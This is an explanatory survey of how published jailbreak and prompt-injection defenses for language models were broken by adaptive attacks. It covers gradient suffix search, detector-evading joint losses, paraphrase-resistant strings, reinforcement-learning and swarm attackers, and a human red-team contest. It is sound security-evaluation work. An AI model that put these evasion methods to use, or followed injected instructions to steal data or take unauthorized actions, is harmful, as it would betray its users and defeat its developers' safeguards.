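# Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses broken by adaptive attacks, 2023 to 2025

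## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how defenses are tested

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with malware, and many companies now connect them to email, web pages and files to do work for users. The model receives all of this input as text, so someone who chooses that text carefully can steer the model away from what its developer or user wanted. Since 2023 researchers have published many defenses against such attacks and reported attack success near zero for most of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve of these defenses with attacks tailored to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

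### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a tutoring model not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads a finished essay aloud, and the model writes the essay as part of the scene. The user is the attacker, and the victim is the developer, whose rule was broken. In more serious cases, the victims also include anyone harmed by what the user does with the answer.

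In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the reviews of a kettle, and one reviewer has added a line telling AI systems to recommend that kettle above all others. If the summary does so, the reviewer has attacked the user, who may never notice. An attack can do more harm when the assistant can take actions. Nasr and colleagues mention the theft of private data, the deletion of files and unauthorized emails.

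An injected instruction may not look harmful. For example, it might tell an assistant to delete files, which people ask assistants to do every day. A defense against injections therefore has to determine who gave an instruction, whereas a defense against jailbreaks has to judge whether the content is acceptable.

### Success rates and costs

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

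$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the unwanted behavior, the *x*ᵢ are the *N* inputs meant to elicit it, *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply up to *T* tokens, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 otherwise.

The ASR this formula gives depends on several choices. Changing *T* alone could shift it by up to 30 percent under the older scoring methods, and researchers had not agreed on a value. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work and called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless". The ASR also depends on the classifier, and many of those in use misjudged simple cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies.

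Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow per test case. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the cases, each has an ASR of 50 percent, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore advise evaluators to run many attacks and score each case by whichever works best on it. An ASR from single attempts measures something different from an ASR from hundreds of attempts, even when papers use the same name for both.

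A defense can also achieve a low ASR by making the model less useful. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Evaluators therefore report utility, meaning how well the defended system still does its ordinary work, and the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless inputs that the defense blocks as attacks. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran two versions of a simple filter on ordinary instructions and found that it blocked 6 to 9 percent of them, averaged over five models. They judged a loss on that scale untenable. False positives are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a filter that blocks 9 percent of harmless requests blocks about ninety of them for every attack it could catch.

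### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker sees all of the model and the defense, including the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The attacker can use these to compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. With gray-box access, the attacker sees only some of this. In the version that Jain and colleagues propose, the parameters of the language model and of any detector guarding it stay hidden. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, but some services return the probability of each possible token along with the text, and the attacker can sometimes tell from these probabilities that a failed attempt came close.

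Evaluators also set a query budget, the number of times the attacker may try an input on the defended system. Jain and colleagues allow 513,000 model evaluations, the budget of an earlier attack, because they think a realistic attacker has limited means. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker large computing resources, arguing that a defense offers no real computational barrier if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. Researchers still dispute what access and budget an attacker would realistically have against a commercial chatbot.

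Computer security has a standard assumption about an attacker's knowledge, though not about the attacker's budget. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, designers must assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge also saves work, since a defense that withstands that attacker will withstand one who knows less, though the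 reverse does not follow.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest test uses a static attack set, a fixed list of known attack prompts that evaluators reuse unchanged against every defense. This is quick and repeatable, but the prompts are ones that worked on some earlier model at the time of publication. A defender who has seen the list, or trained on something like it, can block every prompt on it but few other attacks.

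A generic optimizer goes further because it searches for new attack strings on the system under test. The most common choice is GCG, a 2023 algorithm that uses gradients to find a token string that makes a model start its answer with chosen words. But evaluators often run it with its published settings and original objective, which don't account for the defense. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is not enough because an attack's inventors tuned it against the defenses that existed at the time, so it may well fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. When an unchanged optimizer fails, the evaluator therefore cannot tell whether the defense is strong or the attack was poorly suited to it.

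An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defense by someone who knows how that defense works. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack built after the defense has been fully specified and restricted only by the agreed threat model (the stated limits on the attacker's goals, knowledge and means). If the defenders then modify their system, the attacker has to start again from the modified version.

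Testing a defense takes such effort because security concerns the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker searches for that input deliberately. Failed attacks therefore support a claim of robustness only to the extent that the attackers tried hard, while one working attack is enough to refute it.

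Any of these tests needs a set of goals for the attacker, and researchers mostly take theirs from a few public benchmarks:

- AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG. It has 500 harmful strings, which the model must output exactly for the attack to count, and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions, where any attempt to comply counts.
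- HarmBench has 510 behaviors, 110 of them involving images, in seven categories that range from cybercrime to copyright violations. Its makers set aside 100 for tuning and forbid tuning on the other 410.
- AgentDojo tests prompt injections against agents, that is, models that call tools such as a calendar or a messaging service for a user.
- InjecAgent also tests injections against models that use tools.
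- OpenPromptInjection does without tools. The injected text tries to switch the model from one text task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, to another, such as detecting spam.

Benchmarks can be used with static or adaptive attacks, so two papers can report results on the same benchmark after tests of very different strength. HarmBench supplies the attacker's goals and lets the tester choose the attack. AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, but Nasr and colleagues also used it with adaptive ones.

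### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had faced this problem before with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gets it wrong. Each color value can typically change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. From about 2014 on, researchers proposed many defenses against such images, and three studies retested batches of them.

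Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose any, and evaded all ten. One method used a second neural network, trained to tell altered images from natural ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98 percent of the alterations made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "altered" as one more class to avoid, and ran their usual attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about a tenth larger than an undefended classifier required. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

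A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, so they were not selecting easy targets. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye's team named obfuscated gradients. These defenses left the classifier as easy to fool as before but made its gradients missing, random, or too large or small to use, so attacks that follow gradients failed. The team's own attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

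The repairs were fairly simple. Where a defense put a step *g* in front of the classifier *f* that has no usable gradient, such as a filter to clean the image, the attack ran the real step going forward and pretended, when computing the gradient, that the step had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

That works because a cleaning filter returns an image nearly identical to the one it received. When a defense used randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. One team's defense resized and padded each image at random, and the team had dismissed an attack over the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". The classifier still got 32.8 percent of images right under the team's own strongest attack, but it got none right under the averaged attack.

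Some of the original results had already suggested that the tests were flawed. One defense re-encoded pixel values, and its inventors reported 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67 percent on images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues used a better one and cut accuracy to 30 percent.

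Defenders then began running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested adaptively by their inventors rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all with an adaptive evaluation in the original paper, and circumvented every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the count is not an estimate of how many defenses fail overall. The result does show that an adaptive evaluation is little guarantee of a defense's robustness. A common fault in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering what the new defense required. The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those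 in the original papers, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

### Training on attacks made inside the loop

Of the two defenses in the 2018 batch that did not depend on obfuscated gradients, the stronger was adversarial training as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had formulated it. They chose the model's parameters *θ* to solve

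$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack that finds the change *δ*, within an allowed set *S*, that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible on an image *x* with correct label *y*. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered image. In practice, the procedure takes several small steps along the gradient to find a *δ* that causes a large error, updates the model on the altered image, and then computes new attacks against the updated model, so the model can't memorize a fixed list of attacks.

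Robustness depended on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a quick one-step attack and the larger image changes, the network adapted to the narrow set of images that attack produces and showed no robustness against a multi-step attack. When they trained with the multi-step attack, the network correctly classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 45.8 percent under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47 percent accuracy under their own attacks and could not invalidate the robustness claim.

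The defense that survived, adversarial training, had failed more than half the time in its inventors' own report. It has improved since. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) correctly classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and 75.28 percent of images under a standard set of four attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in experiments but hard to scale to large models and of little help against kinds of alteration absent from training.

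Both parts of the formula are hard to apply to language models. For images, *S* is a small, well-defined neighborhood of the original picture, but for text an attacker may write anything that fits into the model's input because, as Jain and colleagues point out, no person inspects the prompt for suspicious changes. For the inner search, they estimated in 2023 that attacks such as GCG take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, too much to repeat at every training step. Several language-model defenses have therefore used training examples prepared in advance, which Nasr and colleagues compare to the training on fixed or weak attacks that had already failed for images.

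## How an attack is fitted to a defense, and two studies that retested many

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by running them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates the next batch. The loop ends when a candidate succeeds or the query budget runs out. The attack adapts to the defense mainly through scoring, because the score can reflect the response of the whole system, including any filter around the model.

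Attackers can run the loop by following gradients, training an attacking model with reinforcement learning that rewards high-scoring attempts, asking a language model to revise earlier attempts, or having people write attacks themselves.

### Gradient search

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a suffix to a request and searches for suffix tokens that make the model begin its answer by agreeing. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* the objective is

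$$\min_{x_{\mathcal I}\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal I|}} \mathcal L(x_{1:n}),\qquad \mathcal L(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

Here *x*₁:ₙ is the input, 𝓘 marks the positions of the suffix within it, *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *x*\* is the agreeable opening, *H* tokens long. The loss 𝓛 falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that opening. The attack targets only an opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the full answer, and one suffix can serve many requests. The opening also restates the request, since otherwise the search might find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

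An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly but has to replace a token with a different one, so the gradient only roughly estimates a swap's effect. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the replacements predicted to lower the loss most. It then samples a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, computes each one's true loss with the model, and keeps the best. The published version optimizes a 20-token suffix for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 candidate evaluations per attack.

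An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in that it chooses a single position at each step before comparing replacements. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, GCG produced the exact harmful string in 88 percent of cases and AutoPrompt in 25 percent. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57 and 3 percent.

Suffixes found on open models also worked on some commercial ones. When the attacker could try several suffixes on each request, the attack success rate was 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Running the optimizer longer sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specialized to the models used in the search.

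### Putting the defense into the objective

Because GCG's published loss ignores any defense, the search may settle on a suffix that a detector blocks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, dealt with this by adding a second term:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{joint}}=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{detect}}$$

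The first term is GCG's loss with a different target, the beginning of the action that the attacker wants the agent to take. The second is meant to fall as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless. *α* sets the balance between the two terms, which Zhan and colleagues weighted equally. The sum works only if the agent and the detector divide text into the same tokens. When they didn't, the attack alternated single steps on each term. A fine-tuned detector flagged 61 percent of the original injections, but only 1 percent of the optimized ones aimed at one agent and 10 percent of those aimed at another.

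Some defenses require a different change to the attack. If the defense adds wording to the prompt, the attacker includes that wording while optimizing, so the ordinary loss already reflects it. If the defense paraphrases incoming text, the attack string has to work after paraphrasing, so Zhan and colleagues optimized a second string to make the paraphraser leave the first intact.

The same idea works without gradients. Data Sentinel, one of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested, asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack's score therefore combined how likely the main model was to give the attacker's answer with how likely the second model was to repeat the key.

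A badly chosen score can mislead the evaluator. In a test of StruQ, a defense that trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, Nasr and colleagues let the attacking model choose both the target phrase and the text around it. The attacking model learned to repeat one string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was therefore not evidence of a weakness in StruQ. The team checked all its attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring this way.

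### Attacks without gradients

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change in wording can alter the output greatly and unpredictably. They used GCG, a gradient attack, against only one of the twelve defenses they tested, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a candidate attack, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and the best score counts. After a group of sessions on the same case, the training algorithm adjusts the attacking model's parameters to favor the attempts that scored well. The attacking model was also given the method section of the paper that introduced the defense. Against Data Sentinel, its early attempts all failed. Partway through training,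 a few partly succeeded, and the score then rose quickly as the model refined them. Improvement was more gradual against other defenses.

The search attack improves a pool of attempts without changing the attacking model's parameters. A language model (Gemini-2.5 Pro) reads a sample of past attempts, with their scores and the target's replies, and writes new versions. A separate model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a score that recorded only success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The pool keeps the best attempts of different lengths and kinds so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea too early. Nasr and colleagues tried two versions of this evolutionary search and doubted that the choice between them made much difference.

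People follow the same loop when they try a text, watch what the agent does and revise the text. Attacking image classifiers by hand was hardly worth doing, since simple programs found adversarial images far more effectively than any person could. But Nasr and colleagues observed that experts were still regularly outdoing programs at attacking language models in 2025, so the team also organized a contest for human attackers.

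### Eight injection defenses, March 2025

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses against prompt injection. Three try to detect the attack: a fine-tuned classifier, a language model asked for a yes or no, and a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability (high perplexity). Four change the input, by adding a warning, putting delimiters around outside text, repeating the user's instruction after it, or paraphrasing it. The last fine-tunes the agent's model on injections it had already resisted.

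The test set was a random sample of 100 of the 1,054 cases in InjecAgent. In half of them, the attacker wants the agent to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and in the other half, to fetch private data and send it out. The attacker had white-box access to the agent, the defense and the prompts. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and used a prompt that explained how to use tools. The other ran on Llama3-8B, which was trained to call tools. Zhan and colleagues tested the second agent with only six of the eight defenses. They left out delimiters and the repeated instruction because its fixed conversation format already separated tool output from the rest.

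Without any defense, the original injections succeeded in 56 percent of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense on both agents. Each string took about half an hour to optimize on a single A100 GPU.

The baselines of 56 and 9 percent come from plain injections, with no optimized string attached. The Llama agent's rise from 9 percent to more than 50 therefore reflects both the failure of the defenses and the effect of optimization on the model itself. An appendix separates the two effects, but in only 16 AgentDojo cases. Optimized attacks succeeded in nine cases with no defense, seven with the warning and five with the yes-or-no detector. The defenses may have kept some of their effect, but 16 cases are too few to tell. Zhan and colleagues attribute the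 lower success rates on AgentDojo mainly to its longer inputs, which average 3,823 tokens against 1,033 in InjecAgent.

Comparing adapted and unadapted strings shows the value of adaptation more clearly. When paraphrasing protected the Llama agent, GCG strings optimized without regard to the defense succeeded in 8 percent of cases, and strings optimized against it succeeded in 54 percent. More generally, a string tuned for one defense usually worked better against that defense than strings tuned for others.

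Zhan and colleagues optimized each string only for the agent's first action, but data theft takes two, a weakness that more work might remove. Averaged over the defenses, the adaptive attacks succeeded against the Vicuna agent in 90 percent of direct-harm cases but 68 percent of data-theft cases. Against the Llama agent, the rates were 87 and 57 percent. The study didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary work or test them in combination.

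### Twelve defenses, October 2025

Nasr and colleagues covered jailbreaks as well as prompt injections and used larger models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. They released the work in October 2025, and it later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. They sorted the twelve defenses into four families. Prompting defenses add wording to the model's input. Training defenses adjust the model using attacks prepared in advance. Filtering defenses run a detector alongside the model, and secret-knowledge defenses depend on a test whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

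| Family | Defense | Test cases | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search, people |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning, gradient |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | StruQ | Instructions from the Alpaca collection | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | AgentDojo | Search, people |
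| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search, people |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInjection | Reinforcement learning |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | Search, people |

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best and largely kept the benchmark from the original evaluation. They warn that the results therefore can't be used to rank the defenses against one another. They also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because an injection can't alter such a plan and the attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their finding that every defense they tested was vulnerable doesn't extend to those designs.

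On AgentDojo, the search attack could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task. The organizers hid the models' names and didn't tell contestants that a defense might be running. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200. Contestants therefore had a reason to keep shortening an attack after it worked.

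The published contest rates count successful submissions, not scenarios beaten. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 43.7 percent of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8 percent without it. This doesn't show that Spotlighting helps attackers, since different people may have entered the two challenges and some submitted far more often than others. The tables also list GPT-5 at 0.0 percent with and without the Protect AI detector, although Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge. This discrepancy is unexplained, but it may come from rounding or from the contest's stricter rule, which required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

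### What the same attack does without a defense

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on undefended models. This gives a better baseline than plain injections do, because only the defense differs between the two measurements.

| Model | Static attack, no defense | Search attack, no defense | Search attack, range over seven defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 71–99% |
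| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 61–100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 47–81% |

The ASR on GPT-5 Mini was 75 percent both with PromptGuard and with no defense, so there is no sign that PromptGuard added any protection. With Spotlighting, the ASR on the same model was 47 percent, but part of that resistance came from GPT-5 Mini itself. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, which had no resistance of its own, the ASR with Spotlighting was 99 percent.

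The GPT-5 Mini results also show that a static attack set can reveal very little about a defense. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never succeeded on this model, whether it had one of the seven defenses or none. A new defense tested this way would therefore have received a perfect score even if it had no effect.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and results varied a good deal between runs. The highest GPT-5 Mini figure, 81 percent with the Protect AI detector, is above the undefended rate partly because they excluded attacker tasks that this detector had made impossible. They believe more parallel runs would also bring the ASR on GPT-5 Mini up to a high level, but they did not test this.

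### People against programs

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 20 (69 percent) within 800 queries. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

The comparison favors people because it treats all contestants as a single attacker. Up to several hundred people had a chance at each scenario, while the automated search had one run. Nasr and colleagues think the search would do considerably better with restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

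Other differences are harder to correct for. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and they put more effort into some scenarios than others. A person also takes far longer than a program to make each query, so equal numbers of queries don't represent equal effort. The results support using people alongside programs, since the search failed to break nine scenarios that at least one person broke. They don't establish that a typical skilled person is a stronger attacker than the program.

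### Stronger attackers in 2026

Later work has mostly favored attacks written by language models over gradient search. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG and a model-guided search called TAP to 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP reached an ASR of 45.2 percent and GCG 24.1 percent, although GCG could use the model's gradients and TAP used only its responses. They attribute the gap to GCG's instability when run with a reasonable amount of compute. TAP did better with a stronger attacking model, unless that model's safety training made it refuse. On GPT-5 its ASR was only about 5 percent, and attacks tuned on small open models transferred poorly to GPT-5, unlike the GCG suffixes that had transferred to GPT-3.5 three years earlier.

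Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack, which replaces the single attacking model with teams of agents that search in parallel, share notes and look up the best attempts so far. The system also builds a library of successful strategies over repeated runs. The paper's 100 test scenarios give the attacker a harmless goal, such as logging a health reading while the user is booking a tutor. A model can't pass by refusing harmful requests, so the test measures whether it follows instructions from the wrong source.

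Gemini 4 Argon, a new Google model, had an attack success rate of 90 to 99 percent against six of the seven models tested when allowed up to 320 queries per scenario. Its success rate against the seventh model, itself, was 34 percent. Within 150 queries, three weaker Gemini models failed to break Argon in any of the 100 scenarios, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13. A defense that withstands today's attacking models may therefore fail against the next generation, even if the attack method stays the same.

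These figures describe the models alone, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate injection defenses that Google places around Gemini. They left those defenses on in a smaller test with 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an older Gemini model and a weaker attacker. The attack succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much the separate defenses contributed.

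The same team suggests that human red-teaming may be close to its limit, since fewer than 1 percent of the attacks collected in a large public contest work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But that figure comes from reusing the contest's attacks on newer models, so it resembles a static test and is weak evidence of what skilled people could do if they worked on those models directly.

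Attacks that use reinforcement learning have also developed. Kurakin and colleagues describe RL-Hammer, a 2025 attack that trains a small attacking model using only the success or failure of each attempt. It got injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. A 2026 system, GPT-Red, also uses the attacking model to train the defending one, which brings language models closer to the adversarial training that had worked for images.

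Other researchers can rarely rerun these attacks, because most teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. *AutoDojo* (2026) criticizes the approach of Nasr and colleagues as neither reproducible nor scalable, and offers an adaptive attack that needs few queries. It tested ten injection defenses and found that some still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while an output check in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But keeping known secrets out of a reply is a narrower task than stopping an agent from taking a wrong action. For defenses that control actions, *Adaptive Evaluation of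 Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most of the published evidence again comes from fixed attack sets.

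## Perplexity filters, paraphrasing and random perturbation

The suffixes that GCG finds look like gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and code. The first defenses against them, published in the second half of 2023, relied on this. A perplexity filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Paraphrasing and retokenization alter every prompt to try to stop the suffix from working, and SmoothLLM changes characters at random for the same purpose. Most of these defenses did well against GCG as published, but they offered much less protection against attacks in fluent text, which people were already writing by hand before GCG and which programs could soon generate.

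### Measuring how improbable a text is

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The log perplexity of a text *X* is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})$$

Here |*X*| is the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the result. If a model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the text has a perplexity of 20 and a log perplexity of about 3.

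The simplest filter computes this average over the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. It can miss strange text surrounded by fluent text, because the fluent text lowers the average. For example, using invented numbers, a prompt with 100 fluent tokens that average 3, followed by 20 strange tokens that average 10, has an overall average of (100 × 3 + 20 × 10) / 120 = 4.17, so it passes a filter with a threshold of 4.5.

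A windowed filter instead divides the text into short chunks and blocks the prompt if any chunk scores too high. A window over the odd tokens in the example scores 10, however much fluent text surrounds them. But scores vary more across short chunks than across whole prompts, so a line of code or an unusual name in a harmless prompt can also set off the filter.

### Results against GCG

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five small open models, using each model's own probabilities. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench, so none of those requests would trigger the filter without a suffix. For the windowed filter, they split the requests into chunks of ten tokens and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any chunk. Without a filter, GCG succeeded in 70 to 96 percent of cases on three models, and in 4 and 12 percent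 on the other two. The whole-prompt filter let through 1 percent of the GCG prompts on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter let through none on any model.

Both filters also blocked many harmless prompts. The averages given earlier were 6 and 9 percent, which Jain's team rounds to one prompt in ten, but the rates varied widely between models. The windowed filter blocked 2.5 percent of ordinary instructions with ChatGLM's probabilities and 16 percent with Guanaco's. The team therefore suggested running further checks on flagged prompts instead of refusing them immediately.

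Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, also found, in a much larger sample, that no perplexity threshold cleanly separated attacks from ordinary prompts. They used GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and nearly 175,000 ordinary ones. Almost 90 percent of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every one that contained a real attack string was above 200. But some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times higher still. These included single words and short phrases, especially those with mathematics, code, misspellings or languages other than English.

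To solve this, they added length as a second feature. Many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a complete request and a suffix. A classifier trained on both features caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test set.

Alon and Kamfonas's detector caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of normal text. Its test on GCG was also narrow, because the test attacks came from the same algorithm, at the same default settings, as the training attacks. Alon and Kamfonas expected perplexity to fall if an attacker optimized for it, and they noted that their method would be irrelevant against attack text as fluent as human writing.

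### Adding perplexity to the attack

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to find strings that pass it. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss, in the same kind of weighted sum that Zhan and colleagues later used against detectors. With a tenth of the weight on perplexity, the strings passed the whole-prompt filter almost every time but the windowed filter only about 20 percent of the time. With larger weights, the attack became less effective, and adding the string soon worked less well than making the harmful request without it.

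Shorter strings did somewhat better. Ten-token strings succeeded in 52 percent of cases on average, and 32 percent of them passed a ten-token windowed filter. For twenty-token strings, the figures were 32 percent and 17 percent. An attack has to pass the filter and also succeed against the model, so at most 32 percent of the ten-token strings can have beaten the defended system.

This result was better than earlier work on image defenses had suggested. Carlini and Wagner's attack had fooled an image classifier and its detector together every time. Jain's team attributed the difference to the weakness of text optimizers, which have difficulty satisfying two goals at once. They wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

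Their experiment therefore measured how well GCG could find fluent jailbreaks. Such jailbreaks were already known to exist, because Alon and Kamfonas had failed to detect handwritten ones. The filter's success depended on attackers having no automatic way to produce more of them.

### Attacks in fluent text

Two such methods, both called AutoDAN, appeared in October 2023. The name comes from "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character without restrictions.

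Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, kept GCG's use of gradients but changed the order of the search. GCG starts with a string of fixed length and swaps tokens anywhere in it. This makes fluency hard to reach, because a change to an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. Zhu's team built the text from left to right, one token at a time, as a language model does when it writes. They chose each new token *x* by a score of the form

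$$w\,\log p(\text{target}\mid \text{request},\,\text{text so far},\,x)\;+\;\log p(x\mid \text{request},\,\text{text so far})$$

The first part measures how much the token helps the attack, and the second measures how naturally it continues the text. The weight *w* sets the balance between them, but their influence also varies by position. When many words would read equally well, their fluency scores are close together, so the choice depends mainly on the attack term. The fluency term determines the choice when grammar allows only one continuation, and the attack then has to make progress at a later position.

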